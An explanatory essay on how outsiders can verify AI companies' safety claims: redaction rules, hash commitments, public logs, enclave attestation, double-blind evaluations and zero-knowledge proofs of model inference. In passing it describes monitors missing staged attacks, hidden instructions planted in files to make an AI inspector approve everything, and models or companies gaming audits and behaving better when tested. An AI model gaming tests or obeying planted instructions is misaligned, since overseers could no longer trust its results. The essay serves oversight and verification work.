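In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not think AI had yet doubled the speed of the work (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times,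 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic had some justification for writing "not yet". It thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so the phrase accurately described its best guess. But a reader of the public version could reasonably have imagined a speed-up of 1.3 or 1.5, and wouldn't have known that Anthropic thought the speed-up might have passed two.

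Selective removal can mislead even when there is a good reason for every cut. Take again the 20 staged attacks, of which the monitor caught 12. This time the inspector describes each attack separately, and the company removes the descriptions of six missed attacks because the weaknesses they exploited have not yet been fixed. Readers see 14 attacks, 12 of them caught, so the monitor's success rate appears to be 86% when it was really 60%. Blacking out the six descriptions instead of deleting them would show readers that something was missing, but readers could easily assume that the monitor had caught most of the hidden attacks too.

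Many small cuts can also remove important evidence between them. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's monitoring is seriously inadequate. The company removes ten minor facts, each of which is 1.3 times as likely to turn up if the monitoring is inadequate as if it is sound. Learning any one of them would raise the reader's estimate only to about 25%, so an inspector might honestly call each cut unimportant. If the facts are independent, learning all ten would raise it to about 78%. Whoever writes a redaction statement should therefore judge the cuts as a whole.

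A rule against this kind of distortion could be fairly simple. A company may remove details, but if a careful reader of the full text would reach a noticeably different conclusion, the published version must indicate in which direction. The inspector should decide whether the conclusion would differ. If the evidence is a count, the inspector should publish the total and the outcome even if the company removes the details: "The monitor caught 12 of 20 attacks, and we have withheld the details of six that it missed." If the company won't allow even this, it should have to withdraw the claim undermined by the hidden evidence.

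American securities law already has a rule like this. A company that sells shares to the public may stay silent about many things, but it may not omit an important fact if doing so makes something it did say misleading. The Supreme Court confirmed this distinction in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024). SB 53 likewise forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Neither law requires an outside inspector to compare the full and published versions of a report before publication, so a misleading cut may be discovered only if someone later sues or investigates.

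Stating which way the hidden evidence points reveals much less than publishing the evidence. Companies could still object that the direction is confidential, since competitors would learn something about Anthropic's progress if METR wrote that the hidden evidence pointed to a faster speed-up. But Anthropic has already let METR make a similar disclosure, that the hidden examples made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker. An exception might make sense where the direction would point attackers to a particular weakness, if the inspector agreed and the company published the information after fixing the weakness.

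The rule wouldn't cover silent exits, since a company that leaves withdraws all of its evidence and there may be no published claim to correct. To address those exits, METR would have to announce how many companies had started.

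## Sealed records and attested hardware

A redaction statement describes a full text that readers can't see. If Anthropic published METR's uncut November assessment in a few years, readers would want to know that nobody had altered it since. Cryptographers solved this problem decades ago with a method that takes almost no effort. A company publishes a short code computed from the hidden record, and anyone who later receives the record can check that it matches the code.

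### Fixing a record without showing it

The code comes from a hash function, a procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. A common one, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its SHA-256 hash, or to find two files that have the same hash.

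Suppose a company wants to seal the sentence "The monitor caught 12 of 20 attacks." If it published a hash of the sentence alone, an outsider who guessed the wording could hash all 21 versions, from "0 of 20" to "20 of 20", and see which one matched. The company therefore attaches a random string of 256 bits to the sentence before hashing it, which makes far too many combinations for any computer to try.

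The published hash is called a commitment. To open it, the company hands over the sentence and the random string, and the reader hashes them together and compares the result with the published hash. If the company has changed 12 to 18, the hashes won't match, and it has no practical way to find another random string that would make them match. It can still refuse to open the commitment or say that it has lost the string, but everybody can see that something is missing.

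A commitment could help with the dispute over METR's study of research speed. If METR published a commitment to the study's full text and gave the Commons committee the random string, the members could check whether any copy Anthropic sent them was complete.

Hash functions can become insecure over time. In 2017 researchers produced two different documents with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function. A company that plans to keep a record sealed for decades should make a fresh commitment with a newer function before the old one fails.

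### One record among 1,024

A company with many sealed records can cover all of them with one published hash by arranging them in a hash tree. With four records, A, B, C and D, the company first hashes each one. It then joins the hashes of A and B and hashes the pair, and does the same with C and D. Finally, it hashes those two results together to get the root, which it publishes. Changing any record would change the root.

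To prove later that C was in the set, the company hands over C, D's hash, and the combined hash for A and B. The reader hashes C, combines the result with D's hash, combines that with the hash for A and B, and checks that the final hash matches the published root. The reader learns nothing about the contents of the other records.

Each doubling of the number of records adds one hash to the proof that a record belongs to the tree. The proof takes three hashes for eight records, four for 16, and ten, or 320 bytes, for 1,024. For the about 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched after finding its fourth hacking incident, 29 hashes would be enough.

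Trees also make it harder to cheat on spot checks. Suppose a company seals 100,000 records in a tree and later destroys or rewrites 1% of them. An inspector who picks 300 positions at random has a 95% chance of picking at least one record that the company can't produce in its original form. If the company secretly kept the originals, it can pass the check only by letting the inspector read them.

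### Logs that anyone can watch

A company could still show one root to the public and a different one to its regulator. A public append-only log makes this much harder. Anyone can read the log, and its operator can add entries but can't change or delete old ones without being caught.

The best-known working example protects websites. When a browser connects to a bank, it relies on a certificate, a signed statement that a particular encryption key belongs to the bank. Many organisations, called certificate authorities, issue certificates, and generally any of them can issue one for any site. In 2011 intruders at a Dutch authority, DigiNotar, issued a false certificate for Google, and somebody used it to spy on people in Iran.

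Engineers at Google then designed a system called Certificate Transparency. Authorities submit certificates to public logs, whose operators arrange them in hash trees and publish signed roots. An operator can supply a short proof that the tree with a new root still contains everything in the tree with an old one. Readers can compare the roots they receive to catch an operator who shows them different trees. In 2015 Google found in the logs that Symantec, then a major authority, had issued a certificate for google.com without Google's permission.

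Certificate logs work only partly because of hashing. Major browsers also reject certificates that come without evidence of logging, so an authority gains little by leaving a certificate out of the log. Website owners can also recognise certificates they never requested. A log of an AI company's incidents would have neither advantage. Nothing would stop working if the company left an incident out, and outsiders couldn't tell a false record from a true one while both were sealed. The main exception is an incident with an outside victim. Hugging Face, for example, could ask to see the entry for the day of the break-in.

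### Sealed court orders

Surveillance orders are just as hard for outsiders to check. American judges can order technology companies to hand over a user's data, and they often seal the order so that the suspect doesn't find out. In 2016 American law enforcement agencies sent Google 27,850 requests for data, covering 57,392 accounts. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, complained that courts forget about sealed orders, so temporary seals become permanent. He proposed a public cover sheet for each order.

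*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) proposes a public log that would do more than a sheet of paper.

| Who posts | What goes on the log | What the public can check |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | A commitment to the order, and the date its seal expires | That an order exists, and after the seal expires, that nobody has changed it |
| Law enforcement agency | A commitment to its request for data, with a zero-knowledge proof | That the request matches an order, without seeing either |
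| Company | A commitment to the data it handed over, with another proof | That the data match the order |
| Courts together | National totals | How much surveillance there is |

In 2016, police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest. Under this system, a forged order would have had no matching commitment from a judge, so an honest company would have refused it.

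The courts can calculate the totals without any judge revealing her own figure. Each judge splits her number of orders into twelve random-looking numbers that add up to it, and sends one to each of twelve appeals courts. Each court adds up the numbers it receives, and the twelve sums add up to the national total. Nobody can work out a judge's figure unless all twelve courts pool the numbers they received.

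In simulations on a single computer with invented data, the proofs were small and most steps were fast. A proof was 287 bytes long and took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to make. Checking that a request matched a particular order took a few milliseconds. An agency could also prove that its request matched one of 1,000 recent orders without revealing which, and checking that proof took about a third of a second. Adding up figures from 1,000 judges took less than 20 seconds, but counting how many judges had issued more than a given number of orders took tens of minutes for about 250 judges. MIT News reported at the time that the researchers were exploring a prototype with particular federal judges.

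Frankle and colleagues admit that technology can't force anybody to keep an honest log. If an agency sends a company a request without logging it, the company can report the omission. But if the two collude, they can post nothing, or post false entries that agree with each other. The researchers would then rely on a judge to notice the discrepancy when the data are used as evidence in a trial, but data from national security cases may never be used that way.

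The NSA's alert-list searches would probably have been missing from the log too, even without collusion, because the agency didn't think the court's rules covered them.

### How attestation works

A commitment can't show which software produced a record. To show that, engineers use a protected area of a processor called a trusted execution environment, or enclave. Phones use enclaves for fingerprint checks and secret keys, as *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) points out. The chip encrypts everything the enclave keeps in memory, so even the computer's owner can't normally read it.

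Attestation is a signed statement by the hardware that identified software ran on it. The details vary between manufacturers, but the process usually goes like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a unique secret into each chip. The chip derives a signing key from it, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for that key.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes each layer of software as it loads. The resulting hashes are called the measurement.
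3. An outsider sends the enclave a fresh random number, so that nobody can replay an old answer.
4. The chip signs the measurement and the random number together.
5. The outsider follows the certificates back to the manufacturer to confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip, then compares the measurement with the expected one.

Only then does the outsider send any secrets, using an encryption key that the enclave created and included in the signed statement.

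Ideally, the source code is public and anyone can work out the expected measurement by compiling the code into exactly the same program, which Huawei's build process made very difficult. Otherwise, an outsider knows only that some fixed program is running. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one manufacturer's enclaves, warns that attestation identifies the code that was loaded but doesn't show that it is correct.

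### A hidden test meets a hidden model

AI developers don't want inspectors to copy their models, and inspectors don't want their test questions to end up in training data. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to protect both by running the test inside an enclave. The developer and the inspector each check the enclave's attestation, then send in the model and the questions in encrypted form. The enclave runs the test and releases a single score. It also signs a statement linking the score to hashes of the model, the questions and the testing code, which goes on a public log.

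The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's cloud using a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are public. They gave the model 500 questions from each of three standard tests. Amazon's enclaves couldn't use graphics chips, the processors that normally run AI models, so the researchers compared the enclave with an ordinary processor and a graphics chip, both unprotected.

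| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | Graphics chip, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers on a knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave costs about 48 times as much as a graphics chip. The paper's headline gives the ratio as 21.7, but that figure fits the unprotected processor. Most of the difference between the enclave and the graphics chip comes from the slow processor, since adding the enclave only roughly doubled the cost.

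Newer graphics chips have built-in protection, which makes overhead much less of a problem. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) puts the overhead at under 7% for a model about the size of the prototype's, and near zero for one roughly nine times larger. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) still calls it impractical to run large models entirely inside enclaves, because of limited memory and lost speed. The biggest models need many chips, and protecting a cluster is harder than protecting one chip.

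In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced that it had tried the idea on a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the pilot. Brundage's organisation, AVERI, supplied questions on subjects such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. They came from a reserve kept by the testing group MLCommons, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own questions. A 2024 trial involving the British institute and Anthropic had used five questions and GPT-2, a model from 2019.

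According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or the answers. AVERI received the answers, not just a score, because its staff had to grade them.

The pilot fell short of its design in several ways. Each side was supposed to be able to confirm that the other's hidden code couldn't send anything out of the enclave, but AVERI couldn't inspect some of Google's code because it was proprietary. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical copy. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation, so the company with the most to gain from seeing the questions was responsible for much of the proof that it hadn't seen them. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement,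 which was reasonable for a first attempt.

Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, give no scores, so their paper shows that the method can work but not how safe the model is. They found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing costs.

Even a perfect version would replace only black-box testing, and the public couldn't judge whether the hidden test was any good.

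### AI inspectors with four answers

Documents and code contain much of the evidence that a test score leaves out. If an AI system reads them for the inspectors, an enclave can show the inspectors which system it was.

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a prototype in which an AI inspector reads a company's private files and answers outsiders' questions about them. It can give only four replies ("true", "false", "unsure" or "error"), so each reply conveys at most two bits of information. A session of 40 questions can therefore leak at most 80 bits, too few to reveal a 256-bit secret key. This limit applies to each session, so the company also has to restrict the number of sessions.

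Rowstron tested the system on the code for 21 published computer science papers, treating the code as private. The AI checked whether the code did what its paper described, and classified 18 as matching, two as partly matching and one as not matching. When Rowstron swapped in the wrong papers, it correctly classified every pair as not matching.

The AI was less reliable on questions of judgement, such as whether the code seemed complete and whether its cryptography was correct. Swapping the papers changed 18 of the 63 answers to these questions, though it should have changed none because the code was the same. In one case the AI said a project's code seemed complete, but a second AI tool with full access found the source files were empty shells. This is a serious weakness because safety inspectors mostly need answers to questions of judgement, though better models may reduce it.

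The prototype also did not keep the files fully private. Rowstron simulated the enclave on an ordinary computer, and the AI model ran on its provider's servers, which received parts of the files.

A company could also hide instructions in its files telling the AI inspector to approve everything. Rowstron's system doesn't prevent this, but it keeps a signed record of what the inspector read, so there would be evidence. Only the company can decrypt the detailed log, and outsiders might need a court order to see it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies the attestable audit to research funding, where applicants may also be tempted to hide instructions for the AI. Its software would remove hidden text from each application before the AI reads it, and record anything suspicious for an auditor. Bicakci hasn't built the system, and acknowledges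 that new tricks could get past the filter.

### What the hardware leaves to trust

Anyone who relies on attestation has to trust the chip's manufacturer. If its signing keys leaked, or a government forced it to misuse them, somebody could produce false attestations that looked genuine. The lowest layers of software on the chip are also closed, so outsiders can't rebuild them. Trask and colleagues argue that the manufacturer and the cloud company would have to collude to cheat a user, which is unlikely in most commercial disputes. This argument is less reassuring if the suspected cheat is a government with power over both companies.

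Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on chips from different manufacturers, so that readers can choose which manufacturer to trust. This makes a score harder to fake, but it also increases the risk of a leak, because an attacker who breached the security of any one chip could steal the model or the test.

Enclaves are also vulnerable to people who can physically tamper with the machine. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) discusses practical attacks, published in 2025, that extract secrets from current enclaves and, on some chips, let the attacker forge attestations. Sakurai thought it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix, and proposed that organisations issue certificates for the chips they look after. An outsider could then check who has custody of a machine, which would add about five milliseconds.

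This is some comfort to cloud customers, since large data centres are well guarded, but an AI developer may own the data centre. In the Gemini pilot, the test questions had to stay secret from Google, and the machine was in Google's cloud. There is no sign that anybody tampered with it, but an evaluator who seriously suspected the developer would want the machine somewhere else. If the evaluator kept it, the developer would have to worry about its model being stolen, a much greater loss than a set of test questions. A host with no stake in the result would be better for both, provided it could guard the machine as well as a large cloud company can.

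### The tested model and the model in use

A signed score applies to one exact version of a model. Any change to the weights changes the hash, even if the model behaves the same way, so a developer would need to repeat the test after each update. The instructions and filters around a model also affect its safety, so the measurement has to include them.

In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the model that customers use runs in another enclave, which starts only if the model's hash matches the one on the public log. Each reply comes with a signed link to the test score, so customers could confirm that they were using the tested model without seeing it. The provider would have to run the whole service in enclaves, not just an occasional test.

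*IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a system that doesn't need special hardware. The provider publishes a hash of its model and a commitment to the details of each reply. An auditor can later pick a reply and demand a mathematical proof that the committed model produced it. Since the provider doesn't know which replies the auditor will pick, it risks being caught every time it substitutes a cheaper or less safe model.

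Neither system would help much with models that a company uses only internally, because there are no customers to check the replies. An inspector could check the attestations instead, but would first need a complete list of the machines, because a model running on an unlisted machine would leave no attestation to check.

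## Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a procedure that convinces a checker that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Unlike an attestation, it doesn't depend on trusting any hardware. A simple game shows how such a proof is possible.

### Two marbles and a coin

Alice has two marbles, one red and one green, that are otherwise identical. Bob is colour-blind and suspects that they are the same. Alice wants to convince him that they differ without telling him which is red.

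Bob holds one marble in each hand, puts his hands behind his back and tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he swaps the marbles. He then shows them to Alice, who says whether he swapped them. If the marbles differ, she is right every time. If they are the same, she can only guess, and will be right half the time. She would guess right ten times in a row about once in 1,000 attempts, and 20 times in a row about once in a million.

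*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) lists the three properties such a proof needs. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true statement always convinces the checker. Soundness means that a prover with a false statement almost always fails. In the marble game, such a prover would pass 20 rounds less than once in a million tries. Zero knowledge means that the checker learns only that the statement is true. Alice's answers tell Bob nothing more because he already knew whether he had swapped the marbles and could have written down the correct answers himself. He still doesn't know which marble is red. He also can't use a recording of the game to convince anyone else, because he and Alice could have rehearsed it.

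Most practical proofs don't need a back-and-forth between prover and checker. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard way to avoid it. The prover first commits to its hidden data, then hashes those commitments and uses the result in place of the checker's coin tosses. Since the prover can't control the hash, it can't choose easy questions, and anybody can check the finished proof later. But a cheat can try millions of false proofs in private and publish only one that passes. Designers therefore make each false proof's chance of passing far smaller than one in a million, often below one in 2^100.

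### Comparing warheads without seeing inside

Physicists have applied the same idea to physical objects. Under a disarmament treaty, inspectors might need to confirm that an object awaiting destruction is a real nuclear warhead. The country that owns it won't let them learn the design, and neither side would trust a computer the other brought to make the measurement.

Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston (2014) proposed a solution in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*. Inspectors fire neutrons through the object and count how many come out at each position. Dense parts stop more neutrons, so the counts form an image of the inside, like an X-ray. To hide this image, the owner preloads the detectors with its negative. The detectors contain droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them, so they need no electronics.

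Here is a version with four positions and a target of 100 at each:

| Position | Neutrons through the reference warhead (secret) | Preloaded count (secret) | Reading for a matching warhead | Reading for a fake with lighter metal at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 70 | 100 | 130 |
| B | 70 | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| C | 45 | 55 | 100 | 100 |
| D | 90 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

The inspectors see only the readings. A matching warhead gives 100 everywhere, which reveals nothing about its design. The fake lets 60 neutrons through at A instead of 30, so its reading there differs from 100.

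Real counts vary by chance, typically by about 10 either way for a count that averages 100, and the preloaded counts have to vary in the same way. If the owner loaded exactly 70 at A and exactly 10 at D every time, repeated readings would vary by about five at A but more than nine at D, and the inspectors could work out the secret counts from the difference. Using more neutrons makes the test more sensitive, because a count that averages 10,000 varies by only about 1%.

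The owner could also cheat by preparing a special set of detectors to suit the fake, with 40 preloaded at A instead of 70. To prevent this, the owner supplies two sets that should be identical, and the inspectors choose which goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the object they are testing. Half the time, the special set ends up behind the wrong object and both readings come out uneven. An owner who tried this with 20 fakes would get all of them past the inspectors less than once in a million attempts, the same odds as with the marbles.

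Glaser and his colleagues tested the method in computer simulations. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues then built a physical version and used it to compare arrangements of metal cubes (*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, 2016).

This method assumes that the reference warhead is genuine. It can show that two objects match, but not that either would explode. If the owner supplied a dummy as the reference, every identical dummy would pass. Inspectors could reduce this risk by picking the reference at random from missiles in service and guarding it afterward, because a country that relies on its missiles to deter an attack is unlikely to fit them with dummies. This safeguard depends on an assumption about the country's motives, which the neutron counts can't confirm.

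### Proving which model answered

*IMMACULATE*, the proposal for spot-checking a model's replies, relies on the provider being able to prove that its committed model produced a particular reply.

A provider can give a zero-knowledge proof of how its model produced a reply because the reply is the result of a very long calculation, mostly additions and multiplications. Scaramuzza and colleagues write such a calculation as C(x, w) = y, where x is the prompt, w the secret weights and y the reply. The provider has to show that it knows weights that match its commitment and make the equation true. For steps that aren't additions or multiplications, such as replacing every negative number with zero, the provider shows that each input and its output appear together in a table of permitted pairs.

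To recheck every step, a customer would need the weights and would have to do as much work as the provider. Instead, the provider turns the record of the calculation into a polynomial (an expression such as 3x² + 2x + 7, but far longer) and commits to it. The customer then checks its value at a few random points. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points. If there are 2^64 possible points, a false record would pass one random check less than once in ten trillion attempts. Real systems are more complicated, but this is why a short check can be enough for an enormous calculation.

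A provider can prove a test score in the same way. It proves that the committed model gave each answer, that a specified computer program graded the answers, and that the grades add up to the published total.

### What the proofs cost

These proofs used to be too slow for large models. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 preprint that reported a proving time of 150 seconds per token on one processor core for a model with eight billion parameters (weights). At that rate, a reply of 1,000 tokens would have taken about 42 hours to prove. As recently as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* put the computation needed for zero-knowledge checks at thousands of times that needed to run the model.

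Researchers were already aiming at larger models. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) proposed a framework meant to handle 671 billion parameters with a proof that stays the same size however big the model is. In August 2026 the start-up Attestable announced results for a model with 31 billion parameters, but noze pointed out that outsiders could not rerun them.

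The biggest public advance came in November. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which the company's researchers built with colleagues at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, of which it uses about 17 billion for any one token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives most of these figures, and the times for proving a request come from Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*:

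| Step | Who does it | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to the weights | Provider, once per model | About 39 minutes, which covers roughly 16 million requests |
| Prove a request of 1,024 tokens | Provider, on one graphics chip | About a minute alone, or under four minutes for a batch of 24 |
| Download the evidence | Customer | 6.5 MB once, then about 19 MB per request |
| Check the proof | Customer, on an ordinary processor | 17 to 21 seconds |

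When proving in batches, FlashProve takes about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours, according to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026).

Proving a reply still takes 72 to 94 times as much computing as producing it, whereas running the model in an enclave on a recent graphics chip may add only a few percent. Providers are therefore unlikely to prove every reply, but they could prove a random sample, as in *IMMACULATE*. If an auditor picked 1,000 replies out of a million, proving them would add 7% to 9% to the provider's computing. If the provider had used a different model for even 1% of the million, the auditor would catch it more than 99.99% of the time.

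The prototype also limits the prompt and reply together to 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, far fewer than an AI agent uses on a software project. The team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify FlashProve's main security guarantees, partly because Claude had helped to build the system and Claude's choices can be hard to audit. But Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't guarantee that the written protocol, the Lean version and the running code all match. Nobody has formally verified the software that generates the proofs. A bug in it couldn't make a correct checker accept a false statement, but it might leak information about the weights.

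Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's model, not on Claude. *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reported that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy it.

If a company did deploy it, inspectors could confirm that the model they had tested was the one customers were using. The researchers also suggest using it to check claims about a model's work, such as a developer's claim that an advanced security model had examined the developer's software for flaws. A proof could show that the model wrote "no serious flaws found" in reply to a particular prompt, but not whether the prompt included all of the developer's code or how many times the developer had asked before getting that answer.

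FlashProve covers only running a finished model, and governments may care more about how developers train new ones. *zero knowledge verification frontier ai training* proposes proofs that a developer followed a declared training procedure, including how much computing it used and how it filtered the data. Such proofs could help countries enforce an agreement to limit training, and the paper argues that the method has to exist before negotiations begin. The goal is to add less than 10% to the cost of training, because no developer would accept doubling the cost of a frontier model. No one has yet shown such a proof for a frontier training run.

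### Why no proof can show that a model is safe

A zero-knowledge proof needs a statement precise enough for a computer to check. "This model is safe" isn't precise enough, because nobody can write a program that takes a model's weights and correctly determines whether the model is safe. The closest statement a company could prove might be "The model with this commitment refused 490 of the 500 requests on this list, according to this grading program."

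That would be useful to know, and a proof could make it almost certain. But somebody still has to judge whether the 500 requests resemble what dangerous users would ask, and whether the grading program correctly identifies harmful answers. They also need to know whether customers get the model with the same instructions and filters, and whether the model behaved better because it detected the test. Scaramuzza and colleagues therefore treat proofs as evidence for auditors to weigh against the rules, not as a replacement for auditors. They mention Volkswagen, which programmed its diesel cars to pollute less during official emissions tests. A zero-knowledge proof that one of those cars had passed its test would have been valid, even though the car polluted more on the road.

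Luck and colleagues show how a dishonest company could get a misleading certificate without breaking any of the cryptography. They studied schemes in which a company proves to an auditor that its hidden model has a property such as accuracy or fairness. If the company knows the auditor's test data before it commits to the model, it can design its training data so that the model does well on the test and badly elsewhere. In one experiment, a model scored over 99% on the audit data but less than 30% on new examples of the same kind. The proof and the commitment tying the company to that model were both correct. Standard statistical comparisons of the training and audit data did not reveal the trick.

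Luck and colleagues then examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Some of those six verdicts are conditional, because the papers lacked details but suggested testing on public data. They stress that they found no errors in the underlying mathematics. The schemes proved how a model performed on one fixed set of data, as intended, but a reader could easily take that as a guarantee of how it would perform in use.

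Their remedy is to have the company commit to its model before the auditor draws test data that the company has never seen. They prove that a model that passes will then also have the certified property in use, within a small margin of error, as long as the data it meets in use are of the same kind as the test data.

Fresh questions for safety tests are harder to get than fresh insurance claims, which arrive every day. To prove its model's answers, the company normally has to run the model on the questions, so it sees them and they are no longer fresh for the next audit. Experts may need weeks to write good new questions about biological weapons. The enclave in the Gemini pilot had an advantage here because it was designed to hide the questions from Google.

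Even fresh questions measure only typical behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in a million, a test of 10,000 random questions has about a 99% chance of missing the problem, whereas an attacker would search for those prompts deliberately.

### The secret weaknesses in cryptography

Claims about cryptography should be much easier to prove than claims about safety, because breaking a code is a precise mathematical task. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December, without revealing their methods, are a good test case. The companies said that the weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics, and that the newer standards depend on different mathematics.

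Secrecy had already caused confusion that week. On Monday, Anthropic published research on a theoretical quantum-computer attack on next-generation cryptography. On Wednesday, the NSA warned of discoveries affecting systems in use but gave no details, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it meant Anthropic's research. British officials confirmed the next day that the two were separate. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the conflicting warnings had unsettled markets.

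Anthropic had been more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages, and on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publication put nobody at immediate risk. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explained that anyone could easily check the attack on HAWK by running the code to see whether it recovered secret keys. The AES result was harder to check because it only made an attack faster. A proof in Lean can help in such cases, but an expert still has to confirm that the theorem means what people think it does.

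Anthropic and OpenAI could let the public test a claim that they can completely break a cryptographic system, without publishing any code. Many such systems use pairs of keys, a public key that anyone can see and a secret key that the owner keeps. Outsiders would create new public keys, and the companies would have to find the matching secret keys or use them to sign messages the outsiders chose. Anyone could check the result almost instantly, and a company that couldn't break the system would have practically no chance of guessing a key.

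The keys would have to come from a source that everyone trusted. An organiser who knew a secret key could pass it to the companies, and somebody could submit a real bank's public key to get the companies to break it. For some algorithms, calculating the public key from a public random number, such as a lottery draw, would solve both problems. Nobody would know the secret key at the start, and the public key wouldn't belong to a bank.

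But this challenge would reveal which algorithm was weak, at what strength, and roughly how long the attack took. Rival researchers would then know where to concentrate. The companies could hide the time by answering on a date fixed in advance, and the algorithm by using a zero-knowledge proof. The organisers would publish one key for each of ten widely used algorithms, and the companies would prove that they had found at least one of the secret keys without revealing which. The agency in Frankle and colleagues' system used the same kind of proof to show that its request matched one of 1,000 court orders. Ideally, the companies would build the proof from hash functions, as FlashProve does, so that it didn't depend on the kinds of cryptography under suspicion.

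Even this challenge would tell attackers something new. The companies have announced "weaknesses", which could mean anything from a complete break to a faster but still impractical attack. Passing the challenge would show that at least one of the ten was completely broken, and would encourage other countries to spend heavily on finding out which. Refusing it might suggest that the weaknesses were only partial. The companies therefore have a reason to avoid the challenge whether or not they could pass it, so the public shouldn't infer much from the fact that they haven't offered one.

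If the weaknesses are partial, the companies could in principle write their argument in Lean and prove in zero knowledge that Lean accepts it. But readers would need to see the theorem to know what had been proved, and the theorem would reveal the algorithm and how much weaker it was.

A challenge also couldn't establish that the public faces no immediate threat, because that depends on what other people have discovered and how quickly they could use it. It couldn't show that the companies reported their findings promptly, either. To let others check this later, the companies could publish a cryptographic commitment to a full record of the discoveries and their dates, then reveal the record once the world had moved to the newer standards. Investigators could compare it with the government's files. The joint statement included no such commitment, though one would have revealed nothing about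 the method.

### What Britain's confirmation adds

Two days before the companies' statement, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was "new" and "valid" and concerned algorithms in use. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Whitehouse declined to name the algorithms.

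The NCSC has the expertise to judge such a claim and no obvious commercial reason to flatter two American companies. But it learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The word "valid" suggests that somebody checked the attack properly, but Martin doesn't indicate whether British mathematicians tested it themselves. If each agency would endorse a mistaken finding one time in ten, two independent checks would both endorse it one time in 100. If the British relied on the Americans' analysis, the chance would still be one in ten.

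The agency also has reasons to welcome the discovery. It has been urging organisations to replace old cryptography, and Whitehouse used the news to insist that its deadlines "aren't optional". It would probably also be reluctant to contradict an American partner in public. But the companies' behaviour supports the claim. They are moving to newer cryptography years earlier than planned, an expense they would be unlikely to take on if they doubted the discovery.

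Whitehouse's opinion is most useful for judging the threat itself, where a mathematical proof would not help. He said there was no immediate threat, that he didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and that about 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. The NCSC has kept its end-of-2030 deadline for the most important systems, which is consistent with his reassurance but harder to reconcile with the companies' rush to finish in the first half of 2027. The companies may be more cautious, have more to lose, or know something about the attack that the British don't. Whitehouse said that questions about who had made the discovery, and why the details weren't public, were "for NSA".

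## Who checks the checkers

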